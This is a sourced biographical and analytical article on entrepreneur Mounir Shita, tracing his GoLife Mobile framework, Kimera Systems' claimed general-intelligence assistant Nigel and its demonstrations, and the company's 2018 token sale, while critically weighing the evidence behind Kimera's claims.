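# Mounir Shita, founder of Kimera Systems: his career and public statements on artificial general intelligence

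## What did Mounir Shita do before he founded Kimera Systems?

Mounir Shita is a technology entrepreneur who founded Kimera Systems in Oregon in 2012. In August 2016, as its chief executive, he announced that the company's software, Nigel, was an artificial general intelligence. Kimera drew attention because it was small and little known, and the largest research laboratories still regarded artificial general intelligence as a distant goal.

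Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve problems across many domains, as people do. Narrow AI is software built or trained for one task or a small set of tasks. For example, a chess program may beat every human player, but it can't learn to read a lease or plan a bus journey by playing more games, while a person who plays chess can learn to do both. Researchers have no agreed test for AGI, so anyone who claims to have built it also has to persuade people to accept the test they used.

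Shita worked in the mobile phone industry before he turned to AGI. The best-documented part of his earlier career is GoLife Mobile, a start-up in Hillsboro, just west of Portland, that tried in 2008 to change how people got software onto their phones. Much of the evidence comes from Silicon Florist, a blog in which Rick Turoczy covered Portland-area start-ups and openly wanted them to succeed.

### Education and PayWi

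Very little information is available about the years before GoLife. According to Zonebourse, a French-language business directory, Shita received his undergraduate degree from Oregon Institute of Technology and Vestfold University College in Norway. The entry doesn't include the subject, the years, or an explanation of how one degree came from two institutions.

The same entry lists him as a former chief technology officer of PayWi Corp., a provider of wireless financial networks for businesses and consumers. It gives no dates for that post either, so the job may have come before GoLife or overlapped with it. His education and the PayWi job are both plausible, but they rest on a directory entry that no university, news report or statement from PayWi confirms.

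### GoLife Mobile

Zonebourse dates the founding of GoLife to 2007, and event notices and blog posts from 2008 call Shita its founder. James Whitley, the chief executive, called him "my co founder, Mounir" in *Interview with James Whitley, GoLife Mobile*, which is undated but comes from shortly after the company's first beta release. Whitley had spent more than ten years building technology groups and had worked on banking, digital music downloads and health records. He said he had been wondering for a couple of years where technology was heading, and had seen little new on the internet, when he met Shita and they found that they wanted to build the same thing.

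Whitley did the talking from then on. Turoczy's posts on GoLife quote him at length and never quote Shita, so what survives of the company's thinking is in Whitley's words, and it is on Whitley's authority that Shita shared it. (Whitley later took a post at Kimera as well.)

The founders funded more than a year of work themselves before Monster Venture Partners invested. Whitley told his interviewer that they had researched investors around the Pacific Northwest and travelled repeatedly to Seattle to present their plans. He did not give the amount invested, but said that talks about a next round had already begun. Raising money closer to home may have been difficult. In Silicon Florist's 31 March post, *GoLife Mobile* (2008), Whitley complained that Portland had no good network for seeding small companies.

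### How VADOWERX worked

GoLife's main product was a framework, ready-made code on which other programmers build their own applications. In February 2008 Silicon Florist (2008) reported that digital-telepathy, a San Diego company, would develop some of the first applications for it. On 11 March, according to Silicon Florist's *GoLife VADOWERX Framework* (2008), GoLife introduced the framework, by then named VADOWERX, to invited developers and industry executives at its headquarters. When Turoczy visited the product's website that day, every page after the first returned an error, which a reply under the post blamed on technical difficulties.

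VADOWERX addressed a real problem. Phones in early 2008 came in many models, ran many different operating systems, and used networks whose operators had their own requirements, so a developer who wanted to reach all of them had to repeat the same work several times. Whitley called the market "completely fragmented". He explained GoLife's solution in an interview with Turoczy that Silicon Florist published in late March 2008.

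Phone owners installed a single program, a thin client that left most of the work to machines elsewhere. GoLife had written it in Java so that it would run on virtually any handset. Whitley described it as the presentation layer, the part that the user sees. The framework assembled each application and delivered it when and where the user needed it, so the applications did not have to be installed on the phone beforehand.

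Developers built GoLife applications from pre-built components for common functions. Whitley compared the components to LEGO bricks, which could be combined in different ways to make different applications. Web programmers already worked this way with frameworks such as Rails and Zend, a comparison that Turoczy offered and Whitley accepted. VADOWERX added data to the components, so applications that used the same component had access to the same information. To take an invented example, if a restaurant guide and a calendar shared a component that held the user's favourite places, any places saved in the guide would also be available in the calendar. Whitley thought this shared data would become more valuable as people personalised their applications by using them.

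Such a system needs developers who are willing to let others use their work. GoLife built sharing into the framework and let developers decide only how to share. Advertising supported the applications, and GoLife offered developers a portion of the advertising revenue their components brought in, apparently including revenue from applications that other people had assembled. Whitley talked about subscriptions as another possibility, and about delivering the same presentation layer to cash machines, PCs and games consoles.

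It is hard to judge how well any of this worked. Turoczy asked in February whether GoLife might be the first to fulfil software's old promise of "write once, run anywhere", but he was relying on the company's description and did not report trying an application on two different phones. The signs of take-up also come from GoLife. Whitley mentioned a group of developers still chatting with the company after eleven at night. *Building Mobile Applications for Fun and Profit*, a Calagator event notice that includes GoLife's own announcement, lists two projects: an application to send parents live results from an Oregon swim team's meets, and a mobile point-of-sale system for businesses in Latin America. There are no figures for developers, users or revenue. In October 2008 GoLife ranked 42nd of 60 companies in the Portland Start-up Index, a monthly ranking that Silicon Florist reprinted.

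### The parking meter and the hot drink

Whitley wanted to do more than save programmers time. In *Interview with James Whitley, GoLife Mobile*, he said the company existed to let phones interact with the real world. For example, someone stuck in a meeting that is running late should be able to add time to an expiring parking meter from their phone, and someone who wants to play golf should be able to book a round and invite a friend the same way.

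In another of his examples, Whitley said that showing the weather on a phone is useful, but he wanted software that would take account of the cold outside, so that a person walking into a restaurant would hear about hot cocoa before iced tea. This requires more than the parking meter, which needs only a connection and a way to pay because the driver has already decided what to do. To suggest the cocoa, software has to combine the temperature, the person's location and some idea of what people want when they are cold, and then act on the result before anyone asks.

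He returned to the idea at an undated lunch with Turoczy and others, recorded in Cyborg Anthropology's *Notes from a Mobile Encounter with James Whitley of GoLifeMobile*. He said that at a bar, the drink he orders most often should appear higher or larger on the screen. This was partly because a phone has little room, so the software has to choose what to show. The phone would become "a remote control for the world around you". In both conversations he mentioned the tricorder, the hand-held instrument in *Star Trek* that can examine nearly anything.

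The applications GoLife had released by the time of the interview were much simpler. GoSocial let people look at friends' walls and pictures on social networks. StreetNewz let them photograph something in the street, add a headline and post it to friends or to a public website. Whitley described both as demonstrations that did not yet convey the company's story. The shared components could in principle have given an application the knowledge of a person's habits that the bar example requires, but no account from 2008 describes a GoLife product that drew such conclusions by itself.

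The company officially described its purpose in terms similar to Whitley's examples. In a statement that Silicon Florist quoted in early October 2008, it promised "useful, personal, context sensitive services" and referred to ubiquitous computing, the idea that computers will spread into ordinary objects and places until people stop noticing them. None of this mentions artificial intelligence, general or otherwise, so it is weak evidence that the company anticipated Kimera. At most, it shows that Shita helped to found a company whose chief executive wanted software to respond to a person's situation without waiting for instructions.

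### Shita's own work at GoLife

Shita was responsible for GoLife's technology. In late April 2008 he and Greg Applegate, the company's vice president of business development, spoke at Mobile Portland, a local group for mobile developers that GoLife had helped to found. Two event calendars, Calagator (*Mobile Portland*, 2008) and Upcoming (2008), carried the same notice, which gives Shita's title as Founder and President of Technology. According to the notice, the two would explain the difficulties of building a framework that works on many devices, and how they hoped start-ups and "garage developers" would build on it.

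Within weeks he had a different title, "Founder and Chief Innovation Officer" of GoLife. In its links for 10 May, Silicon Florist (2008) shared an invitation with that title from PDXPHP, a Portland group for programmers in the web language PHP, to see him demonstrate how to create applications with VADOWERX. PHP programmers were an obvious audience because GoLife was promising that web developers could build for phones.

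In the spring or early summer of 2008, GoLife hired Edwin Voskamp to lead corporate engineering. Silicon Florist reported the hire between 31 March and late July, judging by its page of GoLife coverage and the order of its posts. Turoczy still called Shita President of Technology in that report, which suggests a date early in that range, though he may have been using an old title. Voskamp had more than twenty years' experience designing distributed information systems for large companies, including American Express and Kraft Foods. He took over the day-to-day management of VADOWERX, which left Shita free to work on technology strategy.

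GoLife also brought in Nigel Deighton, after whom Kimera later named its software. Deighton had been a vice president and research director for more than ten years at Gartner, a firm that sells research on technology markets, where he became known for his predictions about wireless trends. According to Tech Monitor, a technology news site, he was then consulting for established and new wireless companies. Whitley said that Deighton's vision and research would be key to fine-tuning GoLife's strategy and positioning it in the industry. He seems to have been an adviser who also had other clients, but his formal title at GoLife and the date he joined are uncertain.

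### The change of course in October 2008

On 7 or 8 October 2008, Silicon Florist reported that GoLife had announced a change in its business plan on the front page of its website. The iPhone was prominent among the several reasons the company gave. Apple had opened the App Store in July, and GoLife wrote that the phone and its store had "fundamentally changed the perception of mobile devices".

In February, when Apple was about to publish its tools for outside developers, GoLife called itself a fan of the iPhone and presented the tools as an opportunity, because a framework like GoLife's would spare developers from supporting each platform separately. In March, however, Whitley had based his case to Turoczy on a guess that nobody wanted to install and maintain fifty different applications on a phone. The App Store made installing them easy, and people took to it at once. Avatron, a new company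 in nearby Vancouver, Washington, said that nearly a million users had downloaded its file-sharing application in the first week. Silicon Florist quoted that figure days before GoLife's announcement.

GoLife wrote that carriers were also rapidly opening their frameworks to outside developers, and it cited Nokia's acquisition of Symbian, which made a phone operating system, as a sign of consolidation. The company described these changes as good news for mobile software. They no doubt were, but they were less clearly good for GoLife, whose product was a way around closed and incompatible systems. GoLife did not say so publicly. It wrote enthusiastically about location-based services and about chips that might one day let people find their keys with their phones.

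According to the announcement, the credit crisis had hurt small businesses like GoLife and kept the company from expanding the framework as fast as it had planned. Whitley had earlier been in talks about a second round of investment, but it is unknown whether that money arrived.

GoLife said that it would make major revisions to its mobile client. Turoczy admired the company's candour and wrote that if anyone could succeed, GoLife would. No dated, independent account covers what became of the revised client or what Shita did between that October and founding Kimera in 2012. Zonebourse lists GoLife, without an end date, among his former posts, and describes Kimera, too, as a developer of software applications for mobile devices.

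## What was Kimera Systems founded to build, and how did Shita present Nigel?

In its August 2016 launch announcement, carried in insideHPC's *Kimera Systems Delivers Nigel*, Kimera Systems wrote that Shita began work in 2005 on a "single-algorithm, federated approach to artificial intelligence". "Single-algorithm" means that one learning procedure serves every domain. "Federated" here means that the software runs across many devices and has no central brain. If the date is right, Shita was already working on AI when he started GoLife in 2007.

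Other accounts of 2005 are more modest. Gust's *Kimera Systems, Inc*, a company profile on a website for start-ups seeking investors, says Shita started "exploring smart technology" that year and built the technology afterwards. Kimera Systems' press release *Kimera Develops Artificial General Intelligence Decades Ahead of Industry Expectations* (2018) says he began in 2005 by asking what intelligence is. *Kimera Systems Looks To Make Your Android Device Very Smart* (2012), on the technology blog 33rd Square, says he had been working on the system for five years, which points to 2007. He may have taken up the question in 2005 and begun the software two years later, but no document from either year confirms this.

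The claim about 2010 is harder to accept. *Kimera AGI* (2018), by a promoter of the company's token sale that year, quoted Kimera's white paper as stating that the company "created and demonstrated a fully functional AGI solution back in 2010". Kimera did not incorporate until 2012, so Shita would have had to give the demonstration before the company legally existed. The promoter also compared the 2010 version to the first unmanned spaceflight and called it a proof of concept, which is a much weaker claim than "fully functional". No account from 2010 has turned up. In late 2012 Kimera was still asking the public for money to build its system, and in July 2016 it announced that it had been demonstrating Nigel "for more than a year", or since about 2015.

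The number of founders is also unclear. The Gust profile dates the company to January 2012, places it in Beaverton, next to Portland, and lists six employees. Two of them, Shita and a chief operating officer with a background in technology sales, have the title of founder. Kimera called Shita "founder" in July 2016, "co-founder" two weeks later and "founder" again in 2017. Another promotional article, *Kimera Systems*, names Nigel Deighton as a co-founder, while the company described him as one of the technology's principal architects.

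(The same sources fill in a little of Shita's earlier career. 33rd Square credited him with three engineering degrees and added Rælingen Technical College in Norway to the two institutions in the Zonebourse entry. The Gust profile calls him PayWi's founder and lists Burger King among the businesses that used its payment system.)

### A phone that acts without being asked

In November 2012 Kimera was trying to raise $225,000 on Kickstarter. 33rd Square illustrated the idea with the example of a late bus. The phone would alert its owner to a ten-minute delay before they left home, and might find a friend who could give them a lift.

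Engadget's *Kimera Systems wants your smartphone to think for you* has more examples from the same campaign. A phone would recognise which restaurant its owner had entered, analyse the menu and suggest a meal. If the friend they were meeting was stuck at a bus stop, the friend's phone would report the delay, and the owner's phone might suggest walking to a nearby shop to pick up a book from their wish list. Engadget found the plan ambitious, creepy and "perhaps a bit unsettling". The plan closely resembles what James Whitley had wanted at GoLife.

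Kimera planned to use the money to build a "planetary neural network" and the Android software that would connect phones to it. A component called the Salience Engine would identify what mattered to each user at a given moment. Kimera also planned a kit that would let outside developers add the same intelligence to objects, services and places.

The campaign page defined strong AI, Kimera's term at the time for AGI, as a system that should be able to devise its own problems and look for solutions. To do so, it had to "appear as understanding a situation well enough" to find real ones. Finding its own tasks is a demanding requirement, but the software only has to behave as if it understands. By 2016 Shita was claiming more, saying that machines would comprehend what they observed.

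The company hoped to make money from businesses. In the Gust profile, it offered network operators and device makers more revenue and a way to weaken "OTTs", over-the-top services that reach customers through an operator's network but are not part of its business. In July 2016, Kimera announced that private investors had completed its first round of funding, but did not give the amount raised. In the same announcement, it said it would work with developers and manufacturers to build Nigel into apps and devices that people already had, rather than release it as a separate app.

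### How Kimera said Nigel worked

Nigel learned from what people did with their phones. According to the launch announcement, it combined "hard and soft sensor data", which probably means readings from the phone's instruments and information people had entered. The announcement lists location, calendar and contact entries, and the time of day. Nigel was supposed to use these to work out the user's situation, learn what people usually did in such situations, and then do it for them.

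Kimera said that Nigel had no central store of knowledge. It learned through "an ever-growing neural network" whose nodes could be any connected device, and it would learn concepts faster as more people used it. This use of "neural network" is confusing, because AI researchers normally use the term for a mathematical model made of many simple connected units, and deep learning trains such models with many layers. Shita said his approach contained no deep learning, in an interview comment in 33rd Square's *Kimera Systems Announces Game Changing Artificial General Intelligence Technology* (2017). He considered deep learning to be pattern recognition and had "little to no hope" that it would turn into AGI, but said he was open to being wrong.

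Kimera's software needed a convincing privacy policy because it was designed to read people's messages and follow their movements. In 2012 Kimera said that its server had no need to store information, because it acted only on what was happening at the moment, and that users could decide what to share or withdraw altogether. By 2016 Nigel did store each person's data, encrypted in a "personal cloud" that neither Kimera nor other personal clouds could see into, and no private information left its owner's control. The launch announcement doesn't explain how Nigel could learn from millions of people under these conditions. Each phone could in principle share a general lesson and keep the events behind it private, but Kimera did not say whether Nigel did this.

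### The launch in August 2016

Shita started Nigel for its first private test users at a "birthday party" in downtown Portland. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that the party was on a Friday. The date was probably 5 August, since *A bot is born* (Alan, 2016) linked to the report on 9 August.

Shita's published remarks about the launch come from the company's news release, and there seems to be no separate record of what he told the guests. He said people call billions of connected devices smart, "but 'smart' does not include comprehension". In his view, the assistants on most phones were of limited use because their makers had programmed them to react in specific ways. Kimera called Nigel the first commercial human-like intelligence for connected devices and said it had arrived decades before most experts expected.

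Several outlets repeated these claims without testing them. Angela Guess, writing for the data-management site Dataversity, quoted the release at length and identified it as a release. insideHPC ran nearly the same words as an article. Northwest Innovation's *Kimera Systems Launches AI Software* (2016), a short business notice, attributed the claims to the company. GeekWire, by contrast, asked an outside expert for his opinion.

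### "Is everyone there?"

The most prominent demonstration in the launch was an earlier test that GeekWire described as internal. Kimera installed Nigel on the phones of everyone due at a meeting. One person was running late and texted a colleague, "Is everyone there?" The colleague had silenced his phone and never saw the message. According to Kimera, Nigel understood the question from its context, checked location and calendar data, and replied, "Everyone is here except you."

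Kimera did not report how many people were at the meeting, how many times it had tried this, or how often Nigel sent a wrong or unwanted reply. The date is also uncertain. In 2016 the company presented the exchange as early testing from before the launch, but a June 2017 release listed it among the milestones of the private beta, which began with the launch, and said it had happened "on one occasion" (Kimera Systems, 2017). Either the same exchange took place twice or Kimera counted an old test as a result of the beta.

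The reply is more impressive than it looks at first, because the question leaves out nearly everything needed to answer it. A person at the meeting would fill the gaps without noticing. Software has to get each missing piece from somewhere:

| What the reply requires | Where a program could find it |
|---|---|
| "There" means the place of this meeting | The colleague's calendar entry for the current time |
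| "Everyone" means the people invited | The list of attendees in the same entry |
| The sender is one of them | The sender's number, matched to the contacts |
| The sender has not arrived | The location of the sender's phone |
| All the others have arrived | The locations of their phones |
| The colleague has not replied | The unread message on a silenced phone |

Everything in the right-hand column is ordinary phone data, so a programmer could have written a small program for this one purpose. When a message contains "is everyone there" or something similar, the program looks for a current calendar entry that includes both sender and recipient. It then compares the location of each attendee's phone with the meeting place. If only the sender is missing, and the recipient hasn't opened the message after a minute or two, it sends the sentence that Nigel sent. The late attendee would receive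 the same text from this program, even though it learns nothing and can't answer any other question.

The test therefore can't show whether Nigel was general or narrow. Shita said the episode showed the difference between Nigel and Apple's assistant, Siri, which he said could not have answered. Siri may well have been unable to answer in 2016, but that shows only that Apple had not built this feature. Kimera would presumably reply that, as it stated in its 2017 release, the Nigel algorithm contained no code for specific uses. If that is true, the achievement was real, but nobody can check it by reading a text message. An outsider would need to examine the code or try questions that Kimera had not seen in advance. "Should I still come?" would be a good one, since the answer depends on how much of the meeting is left and whether anyone needs the person who is late.

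The example also does not show how much information would leave each personal cloud. To tell a user who has arrived at the meeting, Nigel must obtain some information about where several other people are and disclose it to that user. Each phone could have sent only a yes or no on whether its owner was there, which would have revealed very little. Kimera said only that Nigel "could see location and calendar data".

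### Etzioni's two questions

GeekWire put Kimera's claims to Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He was sceptical and asked by email, "What can 'Nigel' actually do?" and "How do we evaluate it?"

Kimera could have answered the first with a list of tasks and the number of times Nigel succeeded and failed at each. The second is harder to answer because there is no agreed test. In IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It*, Anna Ivanova, a psychologist at Georgia Tech, recalled a panel where one speaker thought AGI might never happen and another thought it already had. The article recommends that anyone who uses the term should usually attach a benchmark, meaning a fixed test that others can repeat. Kimera attached none to Nigel. There is no sign that Shita or the company replied to Etzioni directly,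 but they kept announcing things that Nigel had learned.

### Menus and cinemas

The launch announcement included a second demonstration, from Super Mobility Week, a trade show in Las Vegas. Kimera said that Nigel learned a person's food preferences and sensitivities, and that when the person paused in front of a restaurant, the phone displayed the menu with only the suitable dishes. The announcement has no figures for users, restaurants or mistakes, although a menu that wrongly includes a dish with peanuts could be dangerous. It also doesn't explain how the phone detected a food sensitivity. A narrow program can easily filter a menu once it has the diner's preferences and a list of ingredients. Kimera said least about how Nigel learned those preferences, which would have been the interesting part.

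The company gave more detail about the cinema test, which it announced on 24 August 2016, about two weeks after GeekWire published Etzioni's questions. Kimera Systems said in *Nigel Artificial Intelligence Learns Common Sense via Observation* that it had told its private testers to go to the movies with Nigel on their phones. It said there was no special programming, "only some guidance provided to beta testers". Nigel observed that a movie theatre is a type of location and that people there treat their phones in similar ways. It then began to dim screens and silence phones when people entered a cinema.

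*Kimera Systems*, a promotional article from 2018, places the test at a cinema in Portland, where the testers were supposed to behave as they normally would. *Nigel AGI*, another promotional article from that year, is by the same promoter as *Kimera AGI*. It describes the learning as linking a cause, the phone's arrival at a cinema, to one of six possible effects: muting the phone, dimming it, doing both, turning up the volume, turning up the volume while dimming the screen, or doing nothing. Nigel needed three days to find the right link.

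This is better evidence of learning than the text message, because Kimera described what Nigel observed as well as what it did afterwards. However, the task was small. If most people in cinemas mute their phones, a program that tallies what people do in each type of place would pick muting from the six options without knowing what a film is or why a ringing phone annoys people. Kimera did not publish the number of testers or visits, or say how often Nigel silenced a phone that its owner wanted to hear. It also did not explain the "guidance", which could have been a harmless instruction to behave normally or a reminder to silence phones that gave Nigel the answer.

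Kimera later said that Nigel silenced phones in any cinema in the world, and presented this as a sign that Nigel could apply its knowledge elsewhere. The strength of this evidence depends on how Nigel recognised cinemas. If it used digital maps, which already label cinemas, a rule learned at one could immediately apply to all the others. It would have been more convincing if Nigel had silenced phones at a play or a funeral without first observing people do so there.

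The release quoted Steve Ardire, an adviser to Kimera, in support. He called common sense learned through observation one of the next "holy grails" of AI and said that no other company had announced anything close.

### The beta opens to Android users

In June 2017 Kimera opened the beta to all Android devices and promised users a share of its revenue. It said the private test had included people in the United States, Europe, Africa and Asia, as well as several of the world's leading technology companies, venture capitalists and AI research groups. It did not name any of them or give the number of users. Kimera also seems to have changed its plan to avoid an app of its own. Product Hunt's *Nigel AGI* (2017), an entry on a website for new products, gives a launch date of 17 October and describes Nigel as an assistant "for your phone".

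The announcement included two new examples. In the first, a man at a restaurant with his spouse rejected every call except the babysitter's. The next time the couple went out to dinner, Nigel silenced all calls except the babysitter's. Kimera concluded that Nigel had started to learn the concept of "a date". A simpler explanation is that the software had recorded which caller the man answered in a restaurant and repeated the pattern, and two dinners with one couple are too little evidence to tell which explanation is right.

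In the second example, Nigel suggested one or two places for lunch instead of listing the twenty nearest. It considered the user's tastes, diet and fitness goals, and whether they had skipped their usual morning run. This is closer to the 2012 standard, because the software has to identify by itself that the missed run is relevant to lunch. But Kimera described what Nigel did in general terms and did not report a specific occasion, user or success rate.

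The company called Nigel's learning "free from any human intervention whatsoever", which is hard to reconcile with a cinema test in which the company had told people where to go. It described Nigel as still at the baby stage. It expected that within twelve months Nigel would read and write at elementary school level and develop a general understanding of cause and effect, social cues and common sense.

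Shita repeated the reading goal a few months later in BBC News' *Nigel*, again saying it was a year away. He also hoped that Nigel would eventually advise people on how to vote, though he said this was still far off. Each user would have their own Nigel, which would work out that person's views and adopt them. "If you are a racist, Nigel will become a racist," he said, although it might push users to change their minds if their views did not make sense. BBC News noted some scepticism in the technology world and described Nigel's achievements so far as limited, mentioning only that it had silenced phones in cinemas.

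By then anyone with an Android phone could ask to join the beta, but no independent test of Nigel from those months or earlier has turned up. The closest is a statement by Ben Larson of Pacific Alpine Investment Group in Kimera's July 2016 funding announcement. Larson said his group had examined Nigel in depth and spoken to several AI experts before investing, and he called Nigel's capabilities "mind-blowing". He did not name the experts or describe what they had seen Nigel do.

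## How did Shita try to finance Nigel in 2018, and what came of it?

Kimera's first funding round, which closed in the second quarter of 2016, raised about $500,000, according to a company roadmap from 2018. The roadmap appears in two promotional posts, both titled *KIMERA* (2018), by the pseudonymous writers ogtejiri and TheMichaelMatch. TheMichaelMatch disclosed writing for a bounty campaign, in which a company rewards people for publicising its token sale.

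Shita's plan required millions of phones, but half a million dollars might pay only a few engineers for a year or two. According to the promotional article *Kimera Systems*, a human-like AGI would need trillions of pieces of sensor data. In the second quarter of 2017, according to the roadmap, Kimera's board adopted plans for an initial coin offering (ICO) and Nigel's beta opened to Android users.

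### Why Kimera chose a token sale

In an ICO, a company finances a project by selling newly created digital tokens to the public, usually in exchange for an established cryptocurrency. Kimera asked for ether (ETH), the currency of Ethereum, a blockchain. This is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so that no single owner controls it. Buyers don't normally receive shares in the company. They hope to spend the tokens on its service once that exists, or to sell them at a profit.

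Tokens suited Kimera because it also needed a way to pay the people who would make its network useful. The white paper that set out the sale described combining AGI with smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that carry out payments automatically. A blog post, *KIMERA has produced a series of videos*, reproduces much of the text. In it, Shita credited Nigel Deighton, who died in 2013, with helping him develop a decentralised economic model for the technology.

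Investors were also willing to pay a lot for a stake in AGI. *Kimera*, a post that reprints other parts of the white paper, compares the company with three better-known AI ventures. Google had bought DeepMind for about $550 million, Vicarious had raised $134 million, and SingularityNET had received offers of $365 million for a token sale capped at $36 million. Kimera placed itself "in the same bracket" and expected similar interest. But the comparison is poor evidence of Kimera's value. DeepMind, for example, had published work on a program that learned to play Atari games before Google bought it.

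### The network

The white paper divided Nigel into three layers. The Nigel Middleware was software on the user's device that collected sensor data and carried out Nigel's decisions. Kimera intended to put it in apps first, but manufacturers could build it deep into a device's operating system.

The data went to the user's Nigel Agent, the successor to the "personal cloud" of 2016. Kimera promised to publish the agent's code as open source, so anyone could inspect it and run an agent on any computer they chose. Kimera would host the agents at first but encouraged users to move them elsewhere as soon as possible.

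The learning algorithm ran on AGI Nodes, which Kimera planned to offer to network owners as large as AT&T or Comcast, or as small as a coffee shop or a household. A node would look for causes and effects in the data from the devices it dealt with. Another promotional post, *KIMERA*, gives the example of a person who turns off the bedroom light every night and then silences their phone. Nigel learns that the first event leads to the second and starts to silence the phone when the light goes off.

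Nodes would then compare what they had learned. According to TheMichaelMatch, Nigel would accept something as knowledge only if more than half of the nodes agreed, and a blockchain would record the result. A large number of nodes would make it harder to teach Nigel something false and prevent any government or company, including Kimera, from using it maliciously.

This protection depends on who owns the nodes. A telephone company with 600 of 1,000 nodes could outvote everyone else unless the rules capped a single owner's votes, and none of the posts describes such a cap. Kimera also offered node operators the "ability to bias the intelligence" and to block services on their own networks. That may have appealed to AT&T, but it is hard to reconcile with the white paper's principle that humanity, not powerful organisations, should control the system.

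Much of what people do depends on where they live, so a worldwide majority vote could also reject a real custom that is followed in only one country. Nodes could store such lessons locally instead of sharing them, but Nigel would then need a way to tell a local custom from a false report.

### Who was to earn what

Users would receive tokens every month for their sensor data. According to *What is Kimera* (2018), they could choose to share some or all of it with the network. This would let them control their privacy, but they would presumably earn less if they shared less.

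Developers would earn tokens each time one of their apps ran on a consumer's device. Kimera called the arrangement a "reverse app store" because Nigel would bring an app to the user when it was needed, and could assemble new apps from small existing services. GoLife had promised much the same ten years earlier, and the roadmap lists it as an "early non-AGI incarnation" of the technology. Device makers would receive a continuing share of the value their products created, and node operators would manage how revenue was divided on their own networks.

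The money was supposed to come from cutting out middlemen. If a phone knew that its owner needed a ride, it could connect them directly to a driver, without a company such as Uber being paid to arrange it. TheMichaelMatch put the revenue of middlemen such as Facebook and Google at more than $4 trillion a year, about 5% of world GDP. Those two companies together took in only about $150 billion in 2017, so the estimate must include many other businesses. It also treats their revenue as available to share out, although some of it pays for work that somebody would still have to do if Nigel made the introduction, such as checking drivers and handling complaints.

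### The terms of the sale

Kimera planned to create 2 billion tokens and sell half of them at 0.00036 ETH each. The team would receive 20%, a "Nigel fund" another 20%, and the company's partners in the sale 5%, while 5% would stay locked. The sale was due to start in June 2018. Ether's price moved a great deal that month, but at a rough price of $500, a token cost about 18 cents.

| Part of the sale | Tokens | Value at list price | Value at $500 per ETH |
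|---|---|---|---|
| Private sale | 7.9 million | 2,844 ETH | $1.4 million |
| Promotional pre-sale | 25 million | 9,000 ETH | $4.5 million |
| Pre-sale with 100% bonus | 500 million | 180,000 ETH | $90 million |
| Public sale | 467.1 million | 168,156 ETH | $84.1 million |
| Total | 1 billion | 360,000 ETH | $180 million |

The total is misleading because pre-sale buyers got two tokens for the price of one, paying 0.00018 ETH for each. The 500 million pre-sale tokens must have included the bonus tokens, or Kimera would have had to issue more than the billion it had set aside. The pre-sale could therefore raise at most 90,000 ETH, which reduces the maximum for the whole sale to 270,000 ETH, or about $135 million.

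The sale's minimum, or soft cap, was 75 million tokens. These would raise 27,000 ETH ($13.5 million) at list price, but half that if Kimera sold them all with the bonus. Projects that miss their soft cap often return the money. Kimera's white paper ruled out refunds in general terms, and the promotional posts do not explain what would happen if the sale fell short.

Only the private sale has a reported result. According to the roadmap, it was oversubscribed in the first quarter of 2018, and TheMichaelMatch listed it as sold out. The private sale made up less than 1% of the tokens on offer. Kimera may have received a different amount from the $1.4 million in the table, because the posts don't give the price the private buyers paid, and ether was worth a different amount when they invested.

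Kimera planned to spend 62% of the proceeds on operations and development, 22% on acquisitions, 8% on marketing, 5% on legal costs and 3% on infrastructure. The acquisition money was probably meant for apps that already had users, since the roadmap schedules the first purchases of apps and software development kits for the third quarter of 2018 and the first integration for the fourth.

The posts list 15 team members, including Shita as chief executive and James Whitley, his co-founder at GoLife, as chief operating officer. Four have engineering titles. The nine advisers have titles in token sales, marketing, smart contracts, business and politics, but none in artificial intelligence.

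### What buyers would get

Kimera wrote in the white paper that it would sell its tokens under securities law, because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had yet to find a token that was not a security. Many other companies argued at the time that securities law did not apply to them because they were selling "utility tokens", a means of paying for a service.

That law determined who could buy and when. The private sale was open to foreign investors and to accredited Americans, who meet legal tests of income or wealth. Buyers signed a Simple Agreement for Future Tokens, a contract that would later convert into tokens. The pre-sale was open only to foreigners. Americans who weren't accredited had to wait for the public sale, in which Kimera could raise up to $50 million from US residents under rules called Regulation A+. At June's exchange rate, the public sale was worth about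 $84 million, so Kimera would have needed foreign buyers for at least $34 million of it.

Kimera was candid about the risks in its white paper, writing that its tokens had "no intrinsic worth" and that buyers could lose everything. It also wrote that "the existence of AGI cannot be proven without substantial further development". That is hard to reconcile with its claim of a fully functional AGI in 2010, a year for which the roadmap lists only a functional "first prototype". A lawyer may well have written the statement about proof, but it is more defensible than the 2010 claim, and it means that Kimera's tests had not settled whether AGI existed. The 2016 beta had only about 20 people in Portland, according to the roadmap, although the white paper reports more than a thousand participants over two betas.

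The rights of token holders are equally confusing. Under the risk section, they have no guaranteed vote in how Kimera is run, yet the plan for the sale gives them two of seven board seats and the right to nominate and elect the people who fill them. Management would have two seats, shareholders two, and an independent member one. Kimera could refuse a candidate it considered high-risk after a background check. It also promised to back the tokens with its intellectual property through a "springing trust", which takes effect only when a specified event occurs, but the blog's copy of the white paper does not identify that event.

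### The Rochester Institute of Technology

Kimera's best answer to sceptics was the support it claimed from the Rochester Institute of Technology (RIT), a university in New York State. In its April 2018 release, Kimera said it would share its AGI infrastructure with RIT that autumn. It also said that RIT had contacted Kimera first, supported its approach and would be the first university to use AGI in teaching and research. According to the white paper, RIT had already done due diligence on the theory, algorithm and architecture.

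RIT had people who could have judged the technology. RIT's *Artificial Intelligence*, an article from November 2018, describes a Center for Human-Aware Artificial Intelligence whose researchers had funding from the National Science Foundation and the Air Force, among others. The white paper cites a story on RIT's news site as the source of the announcement, but no university page that names Kimera has been found. Kimera is therefore the only source for the nature of the agreement and of the review behind it.

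The white paper lists "validating its current implementation" among the things RIT was going to do, so even by Kimera's account, RIT had not yet validated the software. A university can decide that a theory is worth studying before it has established that the software works.

The release and the white paper also quote Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, who said that inventing such an algorithm would be among the greatest advances in the history of science. His remark doesn't mention Kimera or suggest that anyone had invented one.

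### An analyst's objection

Adrian Bowles advised caution about this kind of sale in *Blockchain Isn’t Enough to Get Me Excited About AGI-ICOs*, which he wrote for the technology research firm Aragon Research in September 2018 or later. He mentioned at least two AGI companies that were marketing token sales and claimed to need only to scale up what they had. "Effectively, you can buy their tokens but not their product," he wrote. He did not name Kimera, which fits the description, though other companies may have too.

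Bowles argued that such a sale combines two uncertainties, whether the AGI works and whether the tokens are a sound way to finance it. If the venture fails, it may be hard to tell which one caused the failure, and he thought AGI research would suffer either way. He compared the tokens to a $2 lottery ticket, which he would buy to daydream about the jackpot. He hoped that anyone who invested would do so because they believed in the mission and the team.

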